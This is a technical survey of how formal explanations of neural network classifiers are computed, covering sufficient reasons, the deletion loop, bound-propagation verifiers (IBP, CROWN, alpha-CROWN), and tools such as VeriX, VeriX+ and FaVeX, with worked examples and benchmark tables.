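# Computing formal explanations of neural networks with bound propagation and other incomplete verifiers

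## What is computed, and what a verifier can answer

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of input features that provably fixes it. If those features keep their actual values, the predicted class cannot change, however the other features vary within a stated range. Familiar attribution methods, which rank pixels by gradients or fit a simple model around the input, also select features but don't prove that they are sufficient. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites practical evidence that well-known methods of this kind can produce incorrect explanations.

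The proof comes from a neural network verifier, a program that checks a whole region of inputs at once instead of sampling points from it. An explanation typically takes one proof attempt per feature, which means 784 attempts for a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. Verifiers that settle every question exactly are so slow that for years the method was limited to very small networks. Bound propagation is much faster, but the guaranteed limits it computes on the network's scores are sometimes too loose to settle the question. How much of a formal explanation still holds when the limits are too loose depends on a few definitions.

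### Sufficient reasons and the radius

Take a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε > 0. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction at x if

f predicts the same class at x′ as at x, for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ when i is in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε when i is not in S.

Keeping a feature means putting it in S, and freeing it means leaving it out so that it can change by up to ε in either direction. The full set of features always qualifies because nothing can then change, but it explains nothing, so smaller sets are more useful. Huang and Marques-Silva call any qualifying set a weak abductive explanation. They also allow other distance measures, which limit the combined change in the free features instead of limiting each one to ε. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call a qualifying set a robust explanation.

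The condition is easier to work with in terms of the margin g(x′), the score of the originally predicted class at x′ minus the highest competing score. The prediction holds while g is positive, so S is a sufficient reason when the minimum of g over the allowed region is above zero. All a verifier does here is provide information about that minimum.

Explanations were originally defined without a radius. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, let the free features take any value in their domains, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still lets each one range from its lowest possible value to its highest. This is reasonable for a table with a dozen columns. For an image, it means that the kept pixels must force the class whatever values the other pixels take, which seems unlikely for a small set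 of pixels. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with a classifier on three real-valued features, which outputs class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the point (1, 1, 1), with unlimited changes, the only sufficient reason is all three features, because a large enough x₂ or x₃ alone breaks the inequality. If the total change is limited to 1, x₁ alone is sufficient, because x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3 and 4x₁ is 4.

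There is also a more practical reason to use a radius. Checking a candidate S then means asking whether any input near x gets a different class while some coordinates stay fixed. Apart from the fixed coordinates, this is the local robustness question that developers of verification tools have worked on for years. Huang and Marques-Silva generalised the definition so that formal explanation could use those tools.

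In exchange, the guarantee is local. A sufficient reason at ε = 0.1 implies nothing about inputs in which a free feature has moved by 0.2. The radius also shapes the answer itself, as a very small network can show. It has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise), and its margin is

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.75 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

at the input x = (0, 0), with ε = 1. The margin at x is 0.75. If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ varies, the two ReLU terms are equal and cancel, so g is 0.75 everywhere and {x₂} is a sufficient reason. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ varies, then x₂ = 1 gives g = −0.25 and the prediction flips, so {x₁} is not. Now shrink the radius to 0.5. The last term can then exceed the one before it by at most 0.5, g never falls below 0.25, and the empty set becomes a sufficient reason. That is as it should be: if no input within ε changes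 the class, there is no vulnerability for a kept feature to prevent. Huang and Marques-Silva read the explanations in the same way, as irreducible reasons for the absence of adversarial examples within a given distance.

### Minimal and smallest

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can be much larger than the smallest. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-feature classifier for which {x₂, x₃} is minimal, since neither feature suffices alone, but {x₁} is a smaller sufficient reason. De Palma and colleagues call minimal reasons "optimal", a word that a newcomer could easily take to mean smallest.

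One prediction can have several minimal reasons, even of the same size. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model on two integers that outputs class 2 only when both are zero or less. At (3, 2) it outputs class 1, and either integer alone is a minimal reason, because one positive value is enough for class 1.

Finding a smallest reason takes much more computation than finding a minimal one. Ignatiev and colleagues show that a minimal reason takes a number of solver calls that grows linearly with the number of features. Finding a smallest one is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, the problem combines a search over candidate sets with a check over all inputs for each candidate. Their algorithm proposes the smallest remaining candidate and looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, it then considers only candidates that include at least one of the features the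 counterexample changed. This takes exponentially many calls in the worst case, which is why Ignatiev and colleagues already regarded minimal reasons as the more relevant goal in practice.

### The deletion loop

The standard way to find a minimal reason is a deletion loop. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to machine learning models, and Huang and Marques-Silva liken it to a method from 1991 for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints in linear programs.

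1. Put every feature in S.
2. Take the next feature i in the traversal order, which is simply the order of testing. Query the verifier: does the prediction hold if the features of S other than i stay fixed and all the rest vary within ε?
3. If the verifier proves that it does, remove i from S for good. If not, leave i in S.
4. Go back to step 2 until no untested feature remains, then return S.

S remains a sufficient reason throughout this process, because it starts as one and step 3 shrinks it only after a proof that the smaller set is also sufficient.

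One pass is enough for minimality if the verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A feature i that the loop keeps early on cannot become removable later, even if the loop then frees twenty others. The loop kept i because the verifier found an input z that changes the class and differs from x, by at most ε per feature, only in i and in features that were already free. Freeing more features only enlarges the allowed region, so removing i from the final S would still allow z. Huang and Marques-Silva state the underlying property as monotonicity, meaning that a sufficient reason remains sufficient when one adds features to it.

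On the two-input network, the loop first frees x₁, because the margin stays at 0.75. It then tries to free x₂, finds the counterexample (0, 1), and returns {x₂}. Testing x₂ first gives the same set, because {x₂} is the only minimal reason here. The order matters on the two-integer model, where the loop frees whichever integer it tests first and keeps the other.

### Proved, counterexample, unknown

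The argument for minimality assumes that a missing proof always comes with a counterexample, but practical verifiers can also fail to reach a conclusion. De Palma and colleagues define a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it proves the claim, −1 if it finds an allowed input with a different class, and 0 if it reaches no conclusion. A verifier is sound if it never returns 1 for a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it never returns 0. An incomplete verifier is sound but not complete.

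In the deletion loop an unknown answer is simple to handle: the feature stays in S. Huang and Marques-Silva do this when their solver runs out of time on a query, and they show that the result is still a sufficient reason, though no longer certainly a minimal one. The reasoning is the same as before. Only proofs remove features, so a missing proof can leave a superfluous feature in the set but can never let a necessary one out. An unknown answer therefore costs size and never soundness, and how much size depends on how often it occurs. (The set may still be minimal relative to the verifier, meaning that this particular verifier cannot prove any further feature removable, but even that can fail when a verifier's bounds do not behave monotonically.)

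The papers use "sound" and "complete" in different senses. Huang and Marques-Silva apply the terms to a tool that searches for adversarial examples. Such a tool is sound if every example it reports is genuine, and complete if it misses none. A sufficient reason depends on the guarantee that none are missed, which is called soundness in verification.

Bound propagation alone can only return "proved" or "unknown". If its lower bound on the margin is −0.25, the true minimum may be −0.25 or well above zero. A counterexample has to be an actual input. Tools usually look for one with an adversarial attack, a search guided by the network's gradients, and then run the network once on the candidate to check it.

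### IBP: an interval for every neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in the network with an interval. A free feature enters as [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] and a kept one as the single point xᵢ. To compute the upper limit of each output in a linear layer, IBP uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower limit. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A positive lower limit on the margin at the output proves that the prediction stays the same for every allowed value of the free features. The computation takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the network.

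If x₁ is freed in the running example and x₂ stays at 0, both hidden units receive inputs in [−1, 1]. Both ReLU outputs then lie in [0, 1], and the lower limit on the margin is 0.75 + 0 − 1 = −0.25. The margin could reach that value only if ReLU(x₁) were 0 while ReLU(x₁ + x₂) were 1, which is impossible because the two are equal when x₂ = 0. IBP cannot exclude this combination because it stores a range for each neuron but not how neurons vary together. It therefore returns "unknown", and the loop keeps x₁. With x₂ free and x₁ kept, the limit is again −0.25, but this time the margin can reach it, so the loop keeps x₂ as well. The loop returns {x₁, x₂}, a sound explanation that consists of the entire input.

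How tight IBP's bounds are depends on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that training with a suitable loss can make the network adapt until they are tight. Explanations that take little compute are much easier to obtain for a network trained this way than for one with ordinary training.

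### CROWN: a pair of lines for every ReLU

CROWN keeps some of the information that IBP discards. It bounds the output by linear functions of the input, so terms that depend on the same feature can partly cancel (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*).

The linear layers need no approximation, which leaves the ReLUs. Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU just passes y on, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero; both are linear already. The hard case is an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, whose input can take either sign and whose graph has a kink at zero. CROWN encloses that graph between two straight lines:

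a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ (u / (u − l))·(y − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope a, and it stays on or below the ReLU for every a from 0 (the horizontal axis) to 1 (the identity line).

The computation then runs backwards from the output. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. To bound it from below, CROWN substitutes the lower line for each unstable ReLU that has a positive coefficient and the upper line for each one that has a negative coefficient, since each choice can only make the total smaller. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, and hence, through the weights, of the ReLU outputs one layer further back. Repeating the substitution down to the input gives

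g(x′) ≥ A·x′ + b for every allowed x′,

with a vector A and a number b that come out of the calculation. The minimum of the right-hand side needs no solver. It is A·x + b − ε·Σ|Aᵢ|, where the sum runs over the free features only, because each free feature moves by ε in its most harmful direction and the kept ones do not move.

The procedure needs l and u for every unstable ReLU before it can start. CROWN finds them layer by layer from the front, running the same procedure with each hidden neuron treated as the output. Its running time therefore grows with the square of the depth, which is still polynomial, whereas exact solvers take exponential time in the worst case. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. For efficiency, many tools fold the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer's weights, as described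 here, and bound the margin directly. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives a better bound than treating each score separately.

The slope a of the lower line can still be chosen. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used u / (u − l), the slope of the upper line. On two large ReLU networks, the new rule increased the certified radius by 19 to 26 percent but took roughly twice the computing time.

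In the running example the first ReLU has a positive coefficient and contributes a·x₁. The other has a negative coefficient, and with l = −1 and u = 1 its upper line is 0.5·(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Together,

g ≥ 0.75 + a·x₁ − 0.5·(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 0.25 + (a − 0.5)·x₁ − 0.5·x₂.

With x₂ fixed at 0 and x₁ anywhere in [−1, 1], the lowest value of this expression is 0.25 − |a − 0.5|. CROWN's rule picks a = 1 because u equals |l|, which gives a bound of −0.25. A slope of 0 gives the same bound. So CROWN does no better than IBP on this query, while Fast-Lin's older slope of 0.5 gives +0.25 and would have proved the query. CROWN's rule did better in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but it does worse here because the area around a single ReLU is only a proxy for the final bound on the margin.

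### α-CROWN: slopes chosen for the query

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimize the slopes instead of fixing them in advance. Their method, α-CROWN, gives every unstable ReLU its own slope α between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final lower bound, resetting any slope that leaves the permitted range. (The paper's formula for the lower bound takes a minimum over α, but the surrounding discussion of tightening makes clear that it should be a maximum.) Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so the search remains sound and can stop after any number of steps with the best bound found so far.

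In the example, the bound is 0.25 − |α − 0.5|. Gradient ascent starts from CROWN's slope, α = 1, and decreases α. The bound becomes positive once α falls below 0.75 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at α = 0.5. The positive bound proves that x₁ is removable, and the loop ends with the exact answer.

| Method | Lower bound on g with x₁ free | Answer | Set the loop returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.75 | proved | {x₂} |
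| IBP | −0.25 | unknown | {x₁, x₂} |
| CROWN, slope 0 or 1 | −0.25 | unknown | {x₁, x₂} |
| α-CROWN, slope 0.5 | +0.25 | proved | {x₂} |

In deeper networks, the limits l and u of later neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the same gradient steps can tighten those limits too. This brings the two lines closer to the ReLU. A linear programming (LP) solver, previously the usual tool for this kind of relaxation, treats l and u as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that optimised slopes could therefore give a tighter bound than an LP using the initial limits, while running one or two orders of magnitude faster.

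α-CROWN is still incomplete. Its bound in the example is 0.5 below the true minimum, and no choice of slope closes that gap. Replace the constant 0.75 by 0.4, and the margin with x₁ free is 0.4 everywhere, yet the best bound is −0.1 and the answer reverts to "unknown".

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to settle a query, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the query into cases, bounds each one separately, and keeps splitting the undecided cases until it has proved every case or found a counterexample in one of them. In the modified example, with the constant at 0.4, a split at x₁ = 0 is enough, because neither ReLU is unstable on either side and CROWN computes the exact value, 0.4. For images, tools usually split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, because the work needed to split input ranges grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Bridging Control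 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the current tool of this family processes tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

Bound propagation can stay undecided even after every ReLU has been split, so splitting alone does not make it complete. Xu and colleagues proved this and traced it to the bounds ignoring whether a case is possible. In the modified example, the case "first ReLU on, other ReLU off" is impossible because it requires both x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ < 0, yet its margin of 0.4 + x₁ still falls to −0.6 at x₁ = −1. Xu and colleagues discard such cases by occasionally checking them with a linear program. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the later β-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for each case by using additional multipliers to build the split conditions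 into the bound computation. These methods are complete only if given enough time. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and practical tools stop at a time limit. As De Palma and colleagues stress, even a verifier that is complete in theory then returns "unknown".

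## 2019 to 2023: an exact solver answers every query

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers computed the first formal explanations of neural networks without bound propagation, sending nearly every query to a complete verifier. This gave them minimal reasons, and sometimes smallest ones, but only for small networks.

### A network written as constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, rewrote the network as constraints for a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU gets two numbers y and s, neither of them negative, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input is w·x + b, the constraints are

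w·x + b = y − s,  z = 0 → s ≤ 0,  z = 1 → y ≤ 0.

If z = 0, then s is zero and y equals the input. If z = 1, then y is zero and s equals the absolute value of the negative input. In both cases y is exactly the ReLU's output, whereas CROWN's two lines only bound it from above and below.

A query adds an equation for each kept feature, a range for each free one, and the requirement that the margin be zero or less, which represents a change of class. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the query.

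In the two-input network from the previous section, with x₁ free in [−1, 1] and x₂ fixed at 0, both ReLUs receive x₁. The solver searches for a solution with 0.75 + y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. If both switches are 0, y₁ and y₂ both equal x₁ and cancel. If both are 1, y₁ and y₂ are both zero. If the switches differ, x₁ has to be zero, and so do y₁ and y₂. The left side is 0.75 in every case, so there is no solution and x₁ can be dropped from the explanation. IBP and CROWN left this query undecided.

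Two kinds of solver can handle such constraints. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver first lets the switches take fractional values, solves the resulting linear program, and then splits on switches that are neither 0 nor 1. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches over the on/off choices and checks the linear constraints that each choice implies. Many MILP encodings replace the two conditional constraints with ordinary inequalities that contain a large constant, and choosing this constant well requires tight bounds on every neuron. Ignatiev and colleagues used the conditional form to avoid computing these bounds.

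### Small tables and pairs of digits

Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on twelve public datasets with 9 to 32 features, including medical records and votes in the US Congress. Each network had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. The MILP solver, CPLEX, averaged between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds per minimal reason, depending on the dataset, and never took more than three seconds. Yices2, the best of the SMT solvers they tried, was usually slower. It needed up to a minute for one minimal reason and did not finish one of the datasets within half an hour.

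Averaged over the datasets, a minimal reason contained 60.5 percent of the features, and for some inputs the loop could not free any. CPLEX found smallest reasons within the time limit on only nine of the twelve datasets, where they were on average just 0.1 to 2 features shorter than the minimal ones.

Images were much harder. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find a minimal reason. The SMT solvers found none in an hour, and no solver found a smallest reason in that time. The minimal reasons kept 64 percent of the 784 pixels on average, or about 500. They were this large partly because no radius limited how far the other pixels could change.

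Ignatiev and colleagues also noticed how much the traversal order matters. Their loop started at the top left corner and worked down, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but gave little insight into why the network classified the image as a 1. Testing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first, produced explanations they found easier to interpret. Both orders were based on human intuition about images and did not take the network into account.

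Faster tools built specifically for neural networks already existed, but Ignatiev and colleagues did not test them. The loop changes only a few constraints between queries, so they wanted a solver that could add and remove constraints without restarting. Later work gave up this ability for speed.

### Bounded changes to words

Text was the first setting where a radius was hard to avoid. A language classifier turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and if the embeddings of the free words can take any value, the reason usually has to be the whole text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits how far a free word can move, using either a radius around its embedding or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its k nearest words. The box covers replacement by any of those k words, but it also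 includes every point in between, which need not correspond to a word.

Because the changes were bounded, each query was a local robustness question that La Malfa and colleagues could answer with existing verification tools. They used Marabou, an SMT-based solver specialised for neural networks, and Neurify, which worked better on convolutional networks. Their sentiment classifiers had at most 20,000 parameters and took inputs of up to 100 words.

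La Malfa and colleagues wanted the smallest reason, or the one whose words have the lowest total weight, with weights set by the user, so they did not use the deletion loop. One of their two algorithms branches over the words to find the largest set that can be free. The other adds adversarial attacks to the candidate-and-counterexample search of Ignatiev and colleagues. The attacks generate batches of counterexamples that change few words, because a counterexample that changes two words excludes far more candidates than one that changes twenty. Of five examples chosen to show the benefit, the search without attacks took more than two hours on three, while the search with attacks finished on all five, in 9 seconds to 25 minutes.

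The branching algorithm's average time rose from 8 seconds at a radius of ε = 0.01 to 176 seconds at 0.05 and 2,540 seconds at 0.1. The spread across texts was about as large as the average.

La Malfa and colleagues also give some of the clearest evidence that a proof adds something to sampling. Anchors is a popular heuristic that selects features under which the prediction almost always holds in random samples. On one set of film reviews, its explanations for a fully connected network preserved the prediction in 99.6 percent of samples on average, but only 12.5 percent of them were sufficient reasons when the other words could move within their boxes. For a convolutional network on the same reviews, none were. Anchors doesn't claim to hold in the worst case, but these results show that high precision in samples implies little about the worst case. The same solver calls can repair an Anchors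 explanation by finding the fewest extra words that make it sufficient.

### Any robustness tool can answer

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva stated the general connection between robustness verification and explanation. A tool that searches for adversarial examples can be used in the deletion loop if it is sound and complete and can fix chosen inputs at their actual values. Any progress in robustness verification can therefore also be used to compute explanations. The 2024 paper *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* groups this work with VeriX, an image explainer described below, under the name "distance-restricted explanations".

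To test the idea, Huang and Marques-Silva ran Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, more than ten times as many as the 2019 networks. But each has only five inputs, so an explanation takes five queries. They explained three random points per network at two radii. The times ranged from about two seconds to nearly five hours.

Each query had a limit of 4,800 seconds, and some timed out. The published tables list at least one timeout for 29 of the 135 explanations at ε = 0.1 and for 6 of the 135 at ε = 0.05. So even with only five inputs, 35 of the 270 explanations may not be minimal.

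Huang and Marques-Silva also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that splits the features in half and can save queries when the final reason is small. With five features it would have needed more queries than the plain loop, so they did not use it in the experiments.

### VeriX: the least sensitive pixels first

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) extended the deletion loop with a radius to images. Its tool, VeriX, uses Marabou to answer the queries. VeriX also handles networks that output a number instead of a class. For these networks, the reason must keep the output within a tolerance δ of its original value. One example is a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the taxiway.

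Their main addition was a traversal order that comes from the network itself. For each pixel, VeriX changes that pixel alone, runs the network once, and records how far the score of the predicted class drops:

sensitivity(i) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with pixel i altered).

VeriX then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive. To measure a pixel's sensitivity, it sets the pixel to zero in traffic sign images and inverts its brightness in handwritten digits, where zeroing would have no effect on the black background. Measuring all 784 pixels of a digit image takes 784 ordinary runs of the network and doesn't require a solver.

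A simple case shows why such an order can help. Suppose the margin is linear and equals 1 at the input, and freeing each of four features can lower it by up to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If the loop tests the smallest effect first, it frees three features, which lower the margin by at most 0.9 in total, and keeps one. If it tests the largest first, it frees that feature and has to keep the other three, because freeing any of them could push the total past 1. Both reasons are minimal, but the second is three times as large. For a linear margin, testing features in increasing order of true worst-case effect always gives a smallest reason. In a real network, sensitivity only approximates that effect. It measures the effect of changing one pixel at a time, often by much more than ε, and misses how pixels act together.

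The digit classifier in the main comparison had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and an accuracy of 92 percent. The traffic-sign classifier had two small convolutional layers and a layer of 20 ReLUs, and distinguished the ten most common signs in its dataset. Its specification lists no activation function after the convolutions, so those 20 may be its only hidden ReLUs. The radius was 5 percent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 percent for signs.

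| Images | Traversal order | Average size (pixels) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | sensitivity | 180.6 | 175 |
| Digits, 784 pixels | random | 294.2 | 157 |
| Traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | sensitivity | 357.0 | 854 |
| Traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | random | 383.5 | 814 |

The sensitivity order made the reasons 39 percent smaller on digits, but only 7 percent smaller on traffic signs. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten test digits, and the sensitivity order gave a smaller reason in almost every comparison. It is a good heuristic, but it is not guaranteed to beat any given random order.

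Wu and colleagues interpreted the explanations using the counterexamples that Marabou found for the kept pixels. Many of the pixels kept for a handwritten 1 lay in the black background, and the counterexamples showed that the network relied on the absence of white there to rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

The paper's robustness comparison of VeriX and Anchors is less informative than some of its others because the perturbations differ. It reports VeriX explanations as 100 percent robust, while only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits survived 1,000 perturbations each. The VeriX guarantee covers brightness changes of up to 5 percent, but the Anchors test overlaid the explanation on other images from the dataset, and a VeriX explanation might not survive that either. Wu and colleagues also suggest using the size of an explanation as a rough proxy for how far to trust it. A smaller explanation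 is easier to read, but the proof behind it is no stronger than the proof behind any other minimal reason.

In the VeriX experiments, Wu and colleagues gave Marabou 300 seconds per query. They do not report how often it hit that limit, so it is unclear whether timeouts made any of the explanations in the table non-minimal. The average query times, all under three seconds, suggest that timeouts were rare.

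### Why the cost grows so fast

The loop needs only one query per feature, but each query can take a long time. Deciding one for a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Wu and colleagues point out. Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible patterns, so 20 such ReLUs allow about a million patterns and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most patterns in bulk, but how many they can rule out varies from query to query, which is why the ACAS Xu times differ by a factor of thousands.

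The queries also have to run one after another, because each one keeps free all the features that the loop has freed so far. Testing each feature separately, in parallel, would show only which features can be freed while all the others stay fixed. In the two-integer model from the previous section, either integer can be freed, but not both.

Each freed feature also makes the remaining queries harder, because it enlarges the region that the solver has to search and lets more ReLUs switch. This can outweigh the time saved by a smaller radius. For one ACAS Xu point, Huang and Marques-Silva took 46 seconds at ε = 0.1 to find a reason with four features. At half that radius, the loop freed four of the five features instead of one, and the run took 1,111 seconds. The same effect may explain why VeriX needed slightly more time with the sensitivity order than with a random one, since the sensitivity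 order gives smaller reasons and so more queries with large free sets.

Explanations also take longer to compute for larger networks. At ε = 3 percent, explaining a digit took 161 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, 616 seconds with layers of 30, and 4,957 seconds for a small convolutional network. For traffic signs, the same convolutional design took 12,935 seconds, or about three and a half hours, for one image.

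### Larger networks without minimality

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the exact search with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method closely related to CROWN. They acknowledge that the resulting explanations were no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

On digits, with the sensitivity order, replacing the exact solver with DeepPoly raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. Even with a random order, the exact solver gave smaller explanations than DeepPoly, averaging 294 pixels. On traffic signs, DeepPoly raised the average size only from 357 to 385 pixels but saved no time (858 seconds against 854 for the exact solver). Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in size to the smaller radius, at which bounds alone settle most queries.

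DeepPoly let VeriX explain larger networks. VeriX explained a digit classifier with 50,960 ReLUs in about half an hour and a traffic-sign classifier with 106,416 in under two and a half hours. No exact results exist for these two networks, so it is unknown how many of the kept pixels were unnecessary.

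## 2024: bounds set the order, and features are tested in groups

Bound propagation was first used in the search for minimal reasons to sort the features. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, the AAAI version, added small transformers and a comparison with other formal explainers. VeriX+ still sends every query to the exact solver Marabou and uses the bounds only to decide which pixel is tested next, so a loose bound can make the reason larger, but the reason is still sound and minimal.

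### One bound per pixel

VeriX measured a pixel's sensitivity by zeroing or inverting it, which is usually a much larger change than the radius allows. VeriX+ uses the allowed change itself:

1. For each pixel i, replace its value with the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε], cut off at the ends of the brightness range, and hold every other pixel at its value.
2. Run IBP or CROWN to get a lower bound on the score of the predicted class.
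3. Sort the pixels by this bound and test those with the highest bounds first.

A high bound means that changing the pixel alone can hardly lower the score, so the loop can probably free it. Bound propagation also gives an upper bound and bounds on the scores of the other classes, but Wu and colleagues found that sorting by this lower bound alone worked best. For fully connected networks, they chose the software library with the tighter IBP bounds because it led to smaller explanations.

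The largest gain was on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset from the VeriX experiments. With the convolutional design used there, at a radius of 1 percent of the brightness range, the average reason shrank from 569.0 to 355.8 of the 1,024 pixels. This is the 38 percent reduction in the abstract, rounded up slightly. The average covers the first 100 test images, excluding those for which the empty set was sufficient. The new order made reasons 17 to 21 percent smaller on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but only 4 to 5 percent smaller on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

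Wu and colleagues suspect that the old order already came close to the smallest reasons on digits, which would leave little to gain. VeriX's sensitivity measure may also matter. It sets traffic-sign pixels to zero, which changes bright pixels a lot and dark ones hardly at all, so dark pixels seem unimportant even where the network depends on them. Within the radius, though, a dark pixel can brighten as far as any other. Digits don't have this problem because VeriX inverts their pixels instead, and most are nearly black or nearly white, so each changes by about the same amount.

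### The score or the margin

Each query checks the margin between the predicted class's score and a competitor's, but VeriX+ ranks pixels only by their effect on the predicted class's score. It therefore treats a pixel as unimportant if changing it raises a competitor's score but leaves the predicted class's score unchanged.

Suppose the margin is 1 at the input. Freeing pixel b can raise the competitor's score by up to 0.9, while freeing either c or d can lower the predicted class's score by up to 0.4. The VeriX+ order tests b first and frees it. That leaves only 0.1 of the margin, so the loop has to keep both c and d. An order based on the margin tests c and d first, frees both, and keeps only b.

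De Palma and colleagues therefore use the margin in their tool, FaVeX. Keeping the rest of the algorithm unchanged, they compared the original VeriX order, the VeriX+ order, and two margin orders, one using α-CROWN bounds and the other IBP bounds. The table gives the average number of pixels in the reason. FC-10x2 and FC-50x2 are fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each. CNN-3 and CNN-7 are convolutional networks with roughly 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs.

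| Network | Images | ε | VeriX | VeriX+ | α-CROWN margin | IBP margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | MNIST | 0.1 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 79.85 | **70.90** |
| FC-10x2 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 737.02 | 357.26 | **352.26** | 355.52 |
| FC-50x2 | MNIST | 0.2 | 94.02 | **77.46** | 102.35 | 82.74 |
| FC-50x2 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 851.64 | 289.56 | **287.02** | 287.25 |
| FC-50x2 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 310.56 | 222.66 | **204.23** | 220.96 |
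| CNN-3 | MNIST | 0.25 | 282.80 | **247.40** | 289.90 | 254.70 |
| CNN-3 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 765.50 | 468.90 | **462.10** | 466.40 |
| CNN-7 | MNIST | 0.25 | 547.00 | **429.33** | 552.33 | 456.67 |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 945.00 | 735.67 | 733.33 | **729.33** |

On traffic signs and photographs, all three bound-based orders are far better than the VeriX order, and the choice among them makes little difference. For FC-50x2 on GTSRB, the VeriX order kept 852 of 1,024 pixels, while the bound-based orders kept between 287 and 290. The theoretical advantage of the margin amounts to at most 18 pixels in these rows. The last two rows average over only three images, so small differences there mean little.

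On MNIST, however, the α-CROWN order gives larger reasons than the two other bound-based orders on every network, even though its bounds are the tightest, and on three of the four networks it does worse than VeriX. De Palma and colleagues note that orders based on IBP do better on this dataset but don't explain why. One possible reason is that a tight bound describes a pixel's effect while every other pixel is fixed, but the order should reflect its effect once hundreds of others are free. IBP does not let a pixel's opposing influences on different neurons cancel. If freeing other pixels disrupts that cancellation, IBP's looser bounds could give a better order.

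### What the size of a reason indicates

When an input is close to the boundary between two classes, the loop can free fewer pixels, so the reason is larger. Wu and colleagues used this to flag doubtful predictions. On a small digit network, reasons averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier that used both the size of the reason and the network's confidence recognised wrong predictions with 82 percent accuracy on digits and 73 percent on traffic signs. Half of the predictions in these samples were wrong.

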